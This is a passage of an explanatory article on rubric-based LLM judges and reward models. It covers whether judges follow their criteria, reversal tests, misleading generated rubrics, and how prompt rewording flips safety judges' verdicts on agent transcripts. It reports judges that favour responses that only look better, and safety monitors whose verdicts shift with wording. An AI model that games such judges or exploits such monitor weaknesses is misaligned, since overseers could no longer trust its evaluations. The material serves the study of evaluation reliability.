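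With prompted GPT-5.5 as the judge, a Qwen3.5-4B policy trained this way met 1.7 percentage points more criteria on average across four datasets than one trained with a weighted sum. The difference was -0.2 points for Qwen3.5-2B and 0.1 for Llama 3.1 8B. Each result comes from a single training run, so the evidence that the method produces better policies is weak. The method also assumes that one underlying quality drives all the verdicts, which is false when criteria conflict, and that the verdicts are otherwise independent, which is false when criteria are near-duplicates.

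The more promising result is a saving in judging. The same parameters give the amount of information, in the statistical sense, that a verdict would add about a response of quality $z$:

$$I_j(z) = \frac{a_j^2\,\phi(u)^2}{\Phi(u)\big(1-\Phi(u)\big)}, \qquad u = a_j(z - b_j),$$

where $\phi$ is the normal density. This is small for criteria that are far too easy or too hard for the responses at hand. Such criteria are common: depending on the dataset and policy, 52% to 81% of criteria got the same verdict for every response in a group. Yazdani and colleagues had the judge apply the most informative criterion first, updated their quality estimates, and chose the next one. With only half of the criteria judged, the policy scored within 0.1 points of one trained with a weighted sum over the full rubric. Judging a random half lowered the weighted-sum policy's score by 2.3 points. On the medical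 and science datasets, the method halved judging time and shortened each training step by 24–29%. It needs separate calls, because it uses each verdict to choose the next criterion.

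## Does the trained model follow the criterion it is given?

Every rule for combining verdicts assumes that each verdict depends on its own criterion. The notation $r_\theta(x, y, c)$ makes this look automatic, but training can produce a model in which the criterion $c$ has almost no effect:

$$r_\theta(x, y, c) \approx g(x, y).$$

Here $g$ may be an estimate of general quality or a habit learned in training, such as favoring long replies. A model that scores replies by $g$ gives a well-written reply about ibuprofen the same high score on "states that the combination raises bleeding risk" and "suggests a safer painkiller", even if the reply doesn't suggest one. Its scores on a rubric with thirty criteria then provide no more information than a single score.

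### Judges that became classifiers

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence of this. It tested JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus, four fine-tuned judges from 2023. Each had learned one or two judging tasks from a fixed prompt template, and each came close to GPT-4 or beat it on its own test set.

The researchers then had Auto-J and Prometheus judge single aspects of a response, using datasets with their own labels. They ran each judge twice, once with its original general prompt and once with a prompt rewritten for the aspect. The table gives accuracy in percent.

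| Aspect | Auto-J, general prompt | Auto-J, aspect prompt | Prometheus, general prompt | Prometheus, aspect prompt | GPT-4 (prompted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality of answers | 59.6 | 58.3 | 48.9 | 47.9 | 72.5 |
| Factuality of summaries | 53.5 | 53.1 | 46.6 | 44.5 | 72.0 |
| Factuality in dialogue | 64.5 | 63.1 | 53.4 | 51.0 | 84.5 |
| Toxicity | 87.7 | 87.4 | 81.2 | 77.1 | 94.5 |
| Safety | 71.8 | 86.9 | – | – | 98.8 |

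In the first four rows, naming the aspect made both judges slightly worse. This is especially surprising for Prometheus, whose training data included 1,000 different rubrics. Huang and colleagues conclude that the judges had lost their general ability to follow instructions. But in the last row, the safety prompt raised Auto-J's accuracy by 15 points, so the prompt still had some influence on that judge.

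They also trained a DeBERTa classifier on the same data as each judge. The classifier generates no text and is about a twentieth of the judge's size. It scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test set, where JudgeLM scored 82.4%. On the Prometheus test set, its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with those of a 7B language model trained on the same data, but only 0.62 with GPT-4's. Two very different architectures had learned nearly the same function, which supports the description of these judges as task-specific classifiers.

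In LLMBar's adversarial sets, one response follows the instruction and the other only looks better, for example because it is more fluent or longer. The four judges picked the right response 17–47% of the time, worse than guessing, while GPT-4 picked it 64–77% of the time. This suggests that the judges had learned to favor responses that look better over those that follow the instruction.

A model can also respond to only part of a criterion. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024), prompted GPT-3.5 scored texts on named qualities, each described in five different ways. Its scores hardly changed between descriptions. The researchers suspect that it relied on the quality's name and what it had learned about that word in pretraining. If so, a developer who defines "clarity" in an unusual way will still get scores based on its usual meaning.

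### Why ordinary benchmarks miss the problem

Most preference benchmarks attach one label to each pair of responses, so a model that ignores the criterion but judges overall quality well can get a top score. Supplying a criterion with each pair doesn't help much if the response that meets it is usually also the better one overall.

To detect whether a model ignores its criterion, a tester has to change the criterion and keep the responses the same. Removing the criterion shows how much accuracy the model loses without it. Replacing it with one that favors the other response is more informative. A model that ignores the criterion picks the same response under both criteria, so it is right exactly once. Its accuracy on such pairs is 50%, however well it judges quality.

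*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao et al., 2024) introduces a dataset of more than 20,000 examples built this way. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The better essay uses verified nutritional and historical facts under one criterion and considers the economic impact on the food industry under the other. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the data through a process designed so that people would agree with the labels, which also made the criteria fairly easy to apply.

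One study found that existing models made some use of the added criterion but often gave it too little weight. A 7B reward model fine-tuned on reversals did better than prompted GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, including on a test set built by another group. So developers can train a model to use the criterion by giving it examples in which general quality doesn't indicate which response is better, at least when the criteria are clear.

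The conflicts in *Multi-Crit* come from human annotators, who compared two real responses to a question about an image on one criterion at a time. In 315 of the 425 cases, at least two criteria favor different responses. The benchmark's conflict matching rate is the share of these conflicting pairs of criteria for which the judge gets both verdicts right. A judge that gives the same verdict on every criterion would score 0%, and one that flips a coin for each verdict would score 25%.

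The cases average between three and four criteria each. The best prompted models judged every criterion correctly in only 32.8% of open-ended cases and 53.2% of reasoning cases. Judges fine-tuned on overall preferences became better at checking whether a response matched the image, but this improvement didn't carry over well to other criteria.

### Does training on many criteria help?

The judges in Huang and colleagues' study were trained on narrow data. RewardAnything and the RLBFF models were trained on far more varied principles, and each paper introduces a benchmark to test whether its models follow them.

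Yu and colleagues built RABench by combining 50 principles held out of training with prompts from RewardBench. Ten language models wrote responses, each instructed to follow the principle. The four models that had labeled RewardAnything's training data then ranked the responses, using the same voting algorithm. This time two people checked each ranking, and only rankings that both accepted were kept. RABench contains 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 pairs.

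RewardAnything scored 81.9% on these pairs, nearly matching prompted GPT-4.1's 82.5%. But a version trained and tested without any principles still scored 67.4%. Since guessing gives 50%, that version achieved more than half of RewardAnything's margin over guessing. This is probably because the stronger of the ten response writers both wrote better and followed the principle more closely. GPT-4.1 and RewardAnything also had an advantage, because GPT-4.1 was one of the four labelers and RewardAnything had learned from all of them.

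A smaller experiment gives better evidence that RewardAnything uses the principle. In the hard part of RM-Bench, the correct response is short and the wrong one is detailed and well formatted. When the principle was to consider only correctness, the model chose the correct response 82.5% of the time. Its accuracy was notably lower when the principle weighted length and correctness equally. A model that applied the same standard regardless of the principle would have scored the same both times.

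Wang and colleagues built PrincipleBench from human annotations of seven faults, such as repetition, missing information or a reply in the wrong language. They kept a label only if all three annotators agreed, and a pair of responses only if exactly one had the fault. This left 487 cases.

| Model | All cases | Accuracy | Clarity | No repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLBFF scalar model, with the principle | 91.6 | 89.4 | 90.6 | 100 |
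| Bradley-Terry model, no principle | 89.5 | 91.5 | 84.4 | 89.7 |
| RLBFF generative model, with the principle | 83.8 | 84.0 | 84.4 | 82.1 |
| RewardAnything, with the principle | 73.5 | 61.7 | 78.1 | 82.1 |
| R3, with the principle | 67.2 | 66.0 | 56.3 | 79.5 |

The Bradley-Terry model is not given the principle, yet it scores within about ten cases of the best model. It outperforms two models trained explicitly on principles and rubrics, as well as the generative model from the same project. A response with one of these faults is usually worse overall, so a model that judges general quality well can identify it without the principle. The principle seems to help most with repetition and clarity, but these categories contain few cases.

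Position bias probably explains part of why RewardAnything and R3 score low on PrincipleBench, so their scores don't necessarily mean that they ignore principles. Both compare responses side by side, and PrincipleBench counts a comparative judge as right only if it picks the correct response in both orders. Position bias lowered RewardAnything's score on JudgeBench by many points.

The next table shows how well a model can score on each test without using the criterion. The figures for RABench and PrincipleBench are measured, and the others follow from the design of the tests.

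| Test | Score without the criterion | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| PrincipleBench | 89.5% | 50% |
| RABench | 67.4% | 50% |
| Pitis and colleagues' reversals | 50% | 50% |
| Multi-Crit's conflict matching rate | 0% | 25% |

A high score on PrincipleBench is weak evidence that a model follows principles. RABench provides moderate evidence that training on many principles helps models follow them, and the RM-Bench experiment supports this. The strictest test would be to run the fine-tuned models on reversed criteria, using human labels.

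### Reversing medical criteria

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a prompted judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reverses its verdicts when its criteria are reversed. The test used 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by clinicians, and responses from Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Mistral 7B rewrote the criteria to mean the opposite, and the researchers inspected the results. They expected the judge to reverse its verdict every time, but it did so for 16.8% of Gemma's responses and 32.2% of Llama's.

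They interpret this as poor sensitivity to the criterion. The detailed counts are less clear.

| Verdicts on the two versions of the criterion | Gemma's responses | Llama's responses |
|---|---|---|
| One met, the other not met | 168 | 322 |
| Both met | 8 | 31 |
| Neither met | 824 | 646 |

Nearly all the supposed failures are in the last row, where "not met" can be the right answer for both versions of the criterion. For example, a reply that only discusses stomach upset meets neither "states that the combination raises bleeding risk" nor the reversed version, "states that the combination does not raise bleeding risk". The verdict has to change only if the new criterion is a strict negation, such as "does not state that the combination raises bleeding risk". If the criteria were reversed correctly, the only certain errors are the 8 and 31 responses judged to meet both versions.

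The judge passed mostly different responses under the two versions of the criterion, whereas a judge that ignored the criterion would have passed mostly the same ones. Among Gemma's responses, it passed 133 under one version, 51 under the other, and 8 under both. About 7 would pass both by chance if the two sets of verdicts were unrelated. Among Llama's responses, 31 passed both, compared with 29 expected by chance. The verdicts therefore don't seem to reflect either a fixed opinion of each response or a careful reading of the two versions as strict negations. Sampling from the models at a temperature of 1 may also have changed some verdicts at random.

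A second experiment kept the criterion fixed and changed the response. Mistral 7B wrote one response to meet each criterion and one to violate it. The judge got both verdicts right in 37.7% of the 493 pairs and both wrong in 17.8%, while random guessing would give 25% for each. This is a poor result, but it reflects Mistral's skill as well as the judge's. A model this small will sometimes fail to meet a clinician's criterion, and manual inspection may not catch every failure.

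In the last experiment, Bagaria and colleagues trained a small classifier, PubMedBERT, to predict the judge's verdict from the text of the criterion alone. Its balanced accuracy was between 80% and 88%, depending on which model wrote the responses. Guessing or always giving the same verdict would score 50%.

Even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the criteria, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Most responses will meet "advises seeing a doctor if symptoms get worse", and few will meet "gives the correct starting dose and names the guideline it comes from". Criteria that describe a fault, such as "fails to mention side effects", may also be unmet because most responses avoid the fault. The criteria that the judge marked as unmet were longer on average and more often contained words like "fail" and "not". Bagaria and colleagues recognize that difficulty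 could explain the result, so they ran the reversals. A more direct check would be to train the same classifier on human verdicts. Predicting those equally well would mean that the classifier was mostly detecting difficulty, while being able to predict the judge's errors would mean that the judge had a bias.

*Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) offers a better design for a reversal test. It tests personalized reward models, which infer a user's tastes from examples of past choices. The researchers reversed the choices in the examples, used the dataset's rules to confirm that this reversed the correct answer, and counted only cases that the model had judged correctly before the reversal. In a reversal test for rubrics, the same precautions would remove cases in which "not met" is correct both before and after the reversal.

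### Following a bad criterion

A model that does follow its criterion depends on the criterion being good. Pitis and colleagues express this as a bound. Let $\Delta_c$ be the true difference in value between two responses under the right criterion $c$, and $\hat\Delta_c$ the model's estimate of it. If the model gets another criterion $\hat c$ instead, then

$$|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}| \le |\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|.$$

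The first term on the right is the model's error with the right criterion, and the second is how much the wrong criterion shifts its judgement. The second term is zero for a model that ignores criteria, so training a model to follow them also makes it more vulnerable to bad ones.

This matters because developers often have a language model write the criteria. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, DeepSeek researchers Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect before training their own reward model. They compared prompted judges given no principles, principles the judge had written itself, or a filtered set. For the filtered set, GPT-4o wrote the principles and the researchers kept only those that had led it to scores in line with the correct answer.

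| Judge and benchmark | No principles | Own principles | Filtered principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench Chat Hard | 76.1 | 75.9 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o, IFEval pairs | 56.0 | 55.6 | 57.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B, RewardBench Chat Hard | 59.1 | 64.0 | 68.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B, IFEval pairs | 56.1 | 55.8 | 57.3 |

The judges' own principles made almost no difference in three of the four rows. Filtered principles helped in all four, but the filter used the correct answers, which a developer scoring new responses doesn't have. The last column therefore shows what better principles could achieve but doesn't provide a way to find them. Liu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train their model to write principles and apply them in the same output.

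In later work, generated rubrics made judges less accurate. Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rubrics*, had models write a rubric from each query and gave it to a judge. Prompted Qwen3-8B's accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 57.0% to 50.6% when it used its own rubrics. Rubric-ARM pairs a fine-tuned judge with a fine-tuned rubric writer. Using the writer's rubrics lowered the judge's accuracy from 62.0% to 60.8% on RewardBench 2 and from 85.5% to 79.4% on the original RewardBench.

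The harm was very uneven. Here is prompted Qwen3-8B with and without rubrics from Rubric-ARM's rubric writer:

| RewardBench 2 category | No rubric | With rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Precise instruction following | 30.0 | 39.4 |
| Focus | 74.4 | 77.7 |
| Factuality | 52.2 | 47.7 |
| Math | 59.0 | 51.8 |
| Safety | 69.6 | 41.1 |
| Average | 57.0 | 51.6 |

The whole drop in the average comes from the safety category. Without it, the averages would be 53.9 and 54.2. This is plausibly because a rubric written from a harmful request alone lists what a complete answer would contain, so the judge marks down a refusal. Rubrics helped most where the query states the requirements.

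Yue and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash sort a sample of Qwen3-8B's errors by cause. The most common causes were missing criteria (34.2%) and criteria that were misaligned or too rigid (24.1%). Yue and colleagues attribute both causes mainly to writing the rubric before seeing any responses. This fits Shen, Qiu and colleagues' finding that criteria helped GPT-4o only when whoever wrote them had seen sample responses. Telling the judge that the rubric was only an AI-generated reference didn't solve the problem.

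The paper's remedy is a single guide for each domain, which a stronger model writes and revises using 100 labeled cases. These guides raised Qwen3-8B to 70.5% on RewardBench 2 and Rubric-ARM's judge to 75.4%. A guide can include conditional rules, such as when to prioritize factuality, that a plain list of criteria can't easily express. It also benefits from labeled examples of the domain, which the per-query rubrics didn't have.

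More computation at test time doesn't seem to substitute for better criteria. *RubricBench* (2026) compared judges using their own rubrics with the same judges using rubrics written by people. The judges did better with the human rubrics, and extra computation didn't close the gap.

### Training a judge to reject a rubric

In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) trained a judge to decide whether a rubric is worth following. To measure how much rubric quality matters, they first fine-tuned two 8B models to compare responses without rubrics, then had the original models write five rubrics for each test case. GPT-5 rated the rubrics. The table gives the judges' accuracy on 300 cases from the hard part of RM-Bench that had both good and bad rubrics.

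| Rubric | Tulu 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 61.0 |
| Chosen at random | 48.3 | 62.4 |
| Rated high | 58.5 | 74.7 |
| Rated low | 39.6 | 49.3 |

The judges do use their rubrics, although a random rubric changes the results little. A judge that ignored its rubric would have scored the same in every row, but for Qwen3 the difference between a good rubric and a bad one is 25 points. Some of this difference is built in, because GPT-5's ratings of the rubrics depended partly on how well each one separated the better response from the worse one.

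C2 turns this sensitivity into training data. For each pair in a preference dataset, the method measures the untrained model's margin for the correct answer without a rubric:

$$m_0 = \log P(\text{correct}) - \log P(\text{wrong}).$$

The model then writes 16 rubrics, and the method computes the margin $m_k$ with each one. A rubric is helpful if $m_k > \max(0, m_0)$ and misleading if $m_k < \min(0, m_0)$. Suppose the margin without a rubric, $m_0$, is 0.4, so the model gives the correct answer a probability of about 60%. A rubric that raises the margin to 1.2 is helpful, and one that lowers it to -0.8 is misleading. One that lowers it to 0.1 is neither, because the model still gets the answer right. The method keeps the rubric with the strongest effect in each direction and drops the pair if either kind is missing.

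One copy of the model learns to write rubrics like the helpful ones. Another learns with GRPO to judge the responses and to label the rubric as helpful or misleading, and it receives a reward for getting each right. When this judge labels a new rubric as misleading, the system discards its verdict on the responses and runs the judge again without a rubric.

With Qwen3 8B, C2 averaged 78.5% on four preference benchmarks. A judge trained on the same preferences without rubrics averaged 74.7%, or 78.4% when given rubrics from the much larger Qwen3-32B. With Tulu 3, C2 raised the average from 55.0% to 58.3%, but rubrics from Qwen3-32B raised it to 70.4%. Learning to reject bad rubrics can't make up for a rubric writer that produces few good ones. Policies trained with C2's verdicts also did better than those trained with the judge that learned without rubrics. Their length-corrected win rates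 on AlpacaEval 2.0 were 25.0% versus 19.0% for Tulu 3 and 40.9% versus 38.2% for Qwen3.

C2 defines a misleading rubric as one that moves the judge away from the response preferred in the dataset. This definition suits rubrics that a model has written to predict those preferences, but it is a poor fit for criteria that a developer has chosen. If people in the dataset usually preferred detailed answers, "answers in one sentence" would often count as misleading, and the judge would learn to ignore it and score general quality instead. For rubrics written by clinicians or other experts, it would be safer for the judge to apply every criterion and flag any that seem misleading for a person to review.

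## How much does the wording of the prompt change the verdict?

Rewording a criterion should change a judge's verdict only if it changes the criterion's meaning. "Advises contacting a clinician and says why" and "tells the patient to contact a clinician and gives a reason" ask for the same thing, so the ibuprofen reply with the unexplained advice should fail both. If a judge passes it on one and fails it on the other, the difference may come from the wording or from chance, since many judges give different verdicts when the same prompt is run again.

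The excess flip rate separates wording from chance. It is the share of verdicts that change when the prompt is reworded, minus the share that change when the same prompt simply runs again:

$$\Delta_{\text{flip}} = P_{\text{reworded}} - P_{\text{rerun}}.$$

Here is an invented example, in which two judges each assess 200 replies:

| | Changed on rerun | Changed on rewording | Excess flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
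| Judge A | 14 (7%) | 18 (9%) | 2 points |
| Judge B | 2 (1%) | 12 (6%) | 5 points |

Judge B is more sensitive to wording, even though Judge A changes more verdicts after the rewording, because most of Judge A's changes would have happened without it.

A low excess flip rate is not enough to recommend a judge, because a model that ignores its criterion also has a rate of about zero. A fair test therefore has to change the criterion's meaning as well and check that the verdicts change to match.

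### Rewriting a safety policy

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, ran both checks on prompted judges. Each judge read a record of an AI agent's actions and a written safety policy, then answered "safe" or "unsafe". The policy serves as the criterion, though it is longer and contains exceptions. Four of the five judges were small, cheap models of the kind developers use for automated checks, and the fifth, GPT-5.6-sol, was a frontier model.

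Another language model rewrote the policy in three ways that should preserve its meaning. It changed the sentence structure, replaced words with synonyms ("is prohibited from" for "must not"), or moved the exceptions from the sentences they qualify to a section at the front. Three annotators compared the rewrites with the original on six points, including its scope, its exceptions and the level of risk that counts as a violation. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three annotators found all six unchanged. To measure how much verdicts vary when the wording stays the same, the researchers ran the original prompt three times with random sampling turned off, which reduces variation but doesn't remove it.

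The table gives excess flip rates in percentage points, with the noise in the last column.

| Judge | Sentence structure | Synonyms | Exceptions moved | All three | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.3 | -0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 6.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.0 | -1.5 | -0.8 | -0.8 | 6.3 |

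GPT-5.4-mini would look worse than Claude Haiku without the correction for noise. With the correction, the overall effect of rewording is statistically significant for the other three small judges but not for GPT-5.4-mini. Moving the exceptions had the largest effect on three of the four small judges. Weng and colleagues' headline figure is DeepSeek's 9.1%, although Gemini's 10.4% for sentence structure is higher. Gemini also returned malformed output for many rewrites, and counting those failures as changed verdicts raises its overall rate from 7.6% to 26.6%.

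The frontier judge showed no excess flips. Its slightly negative values are consistent with chance, but they may also come from the method. The reference verdict for each case is the majority of the three original runs, which is steadier than a single run.

To test a change in meaning, Weng and colleagues wrote a strict and a lenient version of the policy. Both cover the same risks, but the strict version forbids "any violation", while the lenient one forbids only "clear and significant violations". Switching from strict to lenient changed between 32% (Claude Haiku) and 70.5% (DeepSeek) of each judge's verdicts on 200 cases. Across the five judges, 516 verdicts changed, and all but one went from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should.

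In Weng and colleagues' figures, the change of meaning had more than four times the effect of the equivalent rewrites, even for Gemini, the most sensitive judge. This doesn't support their conclusion that judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength". However, someone who sees only a changed verdict can't tell which kind of change produced it.

A model can also shift its verdicts in the right direction but by the wrong amount. The cases came from ASSEBench, where people labeled each case once by a strict standard and once by a lenient one. Weng and colleagues drew a main sample in which those two labels differ for half of the cases. If the 200 cases had the same mix, DeepSeek probably overreacted at 70.5% and Claude Haiku probably underreacted at 32%.

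### Flips on clear cases

The researchers used the same labels to separate clear cases, where the strict and lenient labels agree, from ambiguous ones, where they differ. A changed verdict is easier to excuse in an ambiguous case, where more than one verdict may be defensible. They therefore called a flip unreasonable if it occurred on a clear case under an equivalent rewrite. Unreasonable flips made up 18% to 43% of all flips for the four small judges.

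This figure is a share of all observed flips, including those caused by noise. Weng and colleagues treat it as an upper bound because moving an exception may make a different rule more prominent. Without the rewrites that move an exception, the range is 15% to 34%. The frontier judge's share was 31%, even though the rewrites caused it to flip no more often than noise did. The excess flip rate on clear cases alone is better evidence that rewording changes some verdicts, even on cases that should be easy. It was 2.7 points for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3 for Claude Haiku, 3.7 for DeepSeek and 6.5 for Gemini.

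In one example, an agent correctly refused a clearly illegal request. The judge's verdict was "unsafe" in every run with the original policy, but "safe" when the policy listed its exceptions first, although none of them applied. The consistent "unsafe" verdict seems to have been wrong.

Weng and colleagues combine their results in a Policy Invariance Score:

$$\text{PIS} = \max\Big(0,\; 1 - 5\big(0.4\,[\Delta_{\text{flip}}]_+ + 0.3\,(1 - R) + 0.3\,U\big)\Big).$$

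Here $[\Delta_{\text{flip}}]_+$ is the excess flip rate with negative values set to zero, $R$ is the share of strict-to-lenient flips in the expected direction, and $U$ is the share of unreasonable flips. GPT-5.4-mini scores 0.70, GPT-5.6-sol 0.54, Claude Haiku 0.47 and DeepSeek 0.28. Gemini scores between 0.03 and 0.41, depending on how the malformed outputs are counted.

The score depends mostly on $U$. GPT-5.6-sol has no excess flips, but it loses 5 × 0.3 × 0.31, or about 0.46, from $U$ alone and ranks below a judge that has some. The three components are more useful than the total, because the researchers chose the weights themselves and set the factor of 5 so that the worst judge would score near zero.

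The results also depend on the policy. When Weng and colleagues repeated the test with a differently structured policy, the excess flip rates ranged from 0.5 to 6.1 points, and GPT-5.4-mini went from the least sensitive of the small judges to the most sensitive. A judge that was stable on someone else's criteria may therefore be unstable on a developer's own.

### Twenty-five judges and four tasks

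Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested more judges on simpler prompts. They took 880 items from datasets with human labels and gave each item to 25 prompted judges under two differently worded instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They also ran each prompt twice to measure noise. The stability results compare each judge only with itself and don't use the human labels.

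| Task | Possible answers | Judges included | Average excess flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 19 | 18.1 points |
| Accuracy of a statement | Yes or no | 24 | 5.7 points |
| Better of two responses | A or B | 20 | 4.5 points |
| More relevant of two passages | A or B | 24 | 3.4 points |

The researchers set two points as the smallest effect that matters in practice. Several judges came from the same companies and may share weaknesses, so the researchers grouped them by company. After that adjustment, only the effects for coherence and accuracy were reliably above two points.

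Coherence stands out mainly because it is rated from 1 to 5. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the ratings into two groups, 1–3 and 4–5, the excess fell from 18.1 points to 7.4. Most of the changed ratings had moved only one step. This supports using yes-or-no criteria, because they have fewer boundaries that a verdict can cross when the prompt is reworded.

The accuracy task is the closest of the four to a yes-or-no criterion. If its average excess of almost 6 points carried over to a rubric with ten criteria, rewording the prompt would change about one extra verdict for every two responses. The excess on this task varied widely between models, from 14 points for Mistral's Magistral Small to only 1.2 for Gemma 4 31B. Model size did not predict it well. Among three Qwen3 models, the excess was 6.0 points for the one with 8 billion parameters, 4.2 for the 14B model and 4.4 for the 32B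 model.

Noise can hide sensitivity to wording as well as imitate it. Suppose a judge answers "met" with probability $p$ under one wording and $q$ under another. If both wordings run twice and the noise is the average of the two, the excess flip rate works out to

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[2p(1-p) + 2q(1-q)\big] = (p - q)^2.$$

If rewording the prompt moves a judge's probability from 0 to 1, the excess is 100 points, but a move from 0.5 to 0.8 gives an excess of only 9 points, even though the judge's verdicts shifted considerably. *JudgeSense* therefore excludes from its averages any judge that agreed with itself less than 90% of the time on a task.

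Through the ordinary API, Claude Haiku agreed with itself on 99.8% of the coherence ratings and had an excess of 20.6 points. Inside an agent program that sent items in batches of fifty, its agreement with itself fell to 68.4% and the excess fell to 12.4 points, so the smaller excess didn't mean that the judge had become more reliable.

Nobody independent confirmed that the paired instructions in *JudgeSense* mean the same thing, a weakness that Weng and colleagues' study avoids. In an earlier version, since withdrawn, one instruction for the accuracy task reversed the meaning of the answers, which inflated the measured sensitivity of every judge. The new version checks for such reversals automatically, but "accurate" and "factually correct" may still set slightly different standards. The sample also includes no OpenAI models and few of the largest models from other companies.

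### Roles, orders and score labels

Many judging prompts begin by assigning a role, such as "You are an impartial judge". *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compared a prompt that starts this way with one that asks for "a fair and unbiased evaluator" and adds step-by-step instructions. Two small OpenAI models, prompted to act as judges, compared pairs of responses to ten questions, twenty times with each prompt. The majority verdict differed between the two prompts in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question.

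That is weak evidence about roles, because the step-by-step instructions changed at the same time. Some of the five changes may also be noise. The two responses in each pair were deliberately close in quality, and when a judge is split almost evenly, chance can reverse the majority verdict across twenty runs. On a larger set of 29 questions, an average of 13.6% of runs disagreed with the majority even though the prompt stayed the same. Turning off random sampling reduced this to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other.

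The order in which a prompt lists the possible scores has a better-documented effect. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, gave six prompted judges the same five score descriptions in ten different orders, so that each description appeared equally often in each position. If position had no effect, a judge would pick each one 20% of the time. When rating summaries, Gemma 3 27B picked the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first position, picking it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while GPT-OSS-120B picked the positions at nearly equal rates.

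When a judge scores several criteria in one call, their order also affects the scores. Xu and colleagues moved each criterion through every position in the list and compared its average scores. The difference between a criterion's highest and lowest averages was usually between 0.2 and 0.5 points on a five-point scale, and at most 0.8. Judging each criterion in a separate call removes this effect, which is another reason to use separate calls when the rubric is long.

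Even the numbering of the scale can change a judge's scores. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested seven prompted judges on five benchmarks with the scale reversed, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, then converted the scores back. As in the excess flip rate, it subtracted how often each judge disagreed with itself on an unchanged prompt. On summaries, the reversal changed between 2.7% and 24.9% of scores beyond this noise, depending on the judge. Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 both kept their original scores about 81% of the time after the reversal. But on an unchanged prompt, Gemma agreed with itself 97.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 86.2%, so the reversal changed four times as many of Gemma's scores beyond noise.

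Reversing a scale is a more severe test than changing a synonym because it contradicts a convention that is very common in training data. Most developers will never do it by accident. Ordinary choices about order and labels may matter less. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that these choices shifted scores somewhat but left the overall distribution much the same for most judges, with Qwen3-8B as the exception. The score attached to a reference answer in the prompt had a much larger effect.

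### Why fine-tuning could help and hurt

All the judges discussed so far were general models that had not been trained to judge. Fine-tuning could make a judge less or more sensitive to the prompt's wording, depending on whether the prompt resembles the training data.

A fine-tuned judge typically learns from thousands of examples in one fixed template. A training example in *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), for instance, surrounds the rubric with rules about what to evaluate and the exact format of the answer. Training raises the probability the model assigns to the right verdict within that template, which would make its verdicts steadier under small changes of wording. As a hypothetical example, suppose a small change lowers the log-probability margin between "Yes" and "No" by 0.5. A prompted judge with a margin of 0.3 would change its verdict, while a fine-tuned judge with a margin of 3 would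 not.

Every training example also has the same template text around the criterion, so the model can learn to judge only when that text appears. The training loss doesn't constrain what the model does under a different template. It may return to its general behavior, answer in the wrong format, or use a shortcut that worked on the training data. A linear probe on the last token could be especially vulnerable, because a new template may end with a different token.

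The evidence that fine-tuned judges are fragile outside their developers' prompt template is suggestive but mostly indirect. Prometheus failed completely when Girrbach and colleagues gave it a new prompt format. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) reports that Prometheus 2 gave "unexpected results" with every custom prompt, but doesn't measure the failures. The researchers kept the developers' template as a result. *JudgeLM* (2023) described fine-tuned judges that overfit to whether their training prompts included a reference answer. The remedy was to randomly leave the reference out of some training examples.

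By contrast, *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) reports that switching between a detailed rubric prompt and a minimal one changed the fine-tuned JudgeLM's scores less than those of a prompted GPT judge. The GPT judge gave one set of answers an average of 6.6 with the detailed prompt and 7.04 with the minimal one. However, the two prompts differ in content as well as wording, so some change may have been appropriate. JudgeLM is also one of the judges that Huang and colleagues found to behave like task-specific classifiers, so its scores may be stable because it pays little attention to its instructions.

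None of these studies measures the excess flip rate of a fine-tuned judge. A direct test would give a backbone and its fine-tuned version the same criteria in several equivalent wordings, both inside and outside the training template. Reversing the criteria would show whether the fine-tuned version's verdicts were stable because they followed the criterion's meaning or because they didn't depend on the criterion.

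### Fine-tuned reward models under rewording

There is better evidence on ordinary reward models, which are not given explicit criteria. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga et al., 2025) tested ten fine-tuned models with high scores on RewardBench by altering that benchmark's prompts and responses in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. These included natural changes, such as paraphrases and typing errors, and artificial ones, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text.

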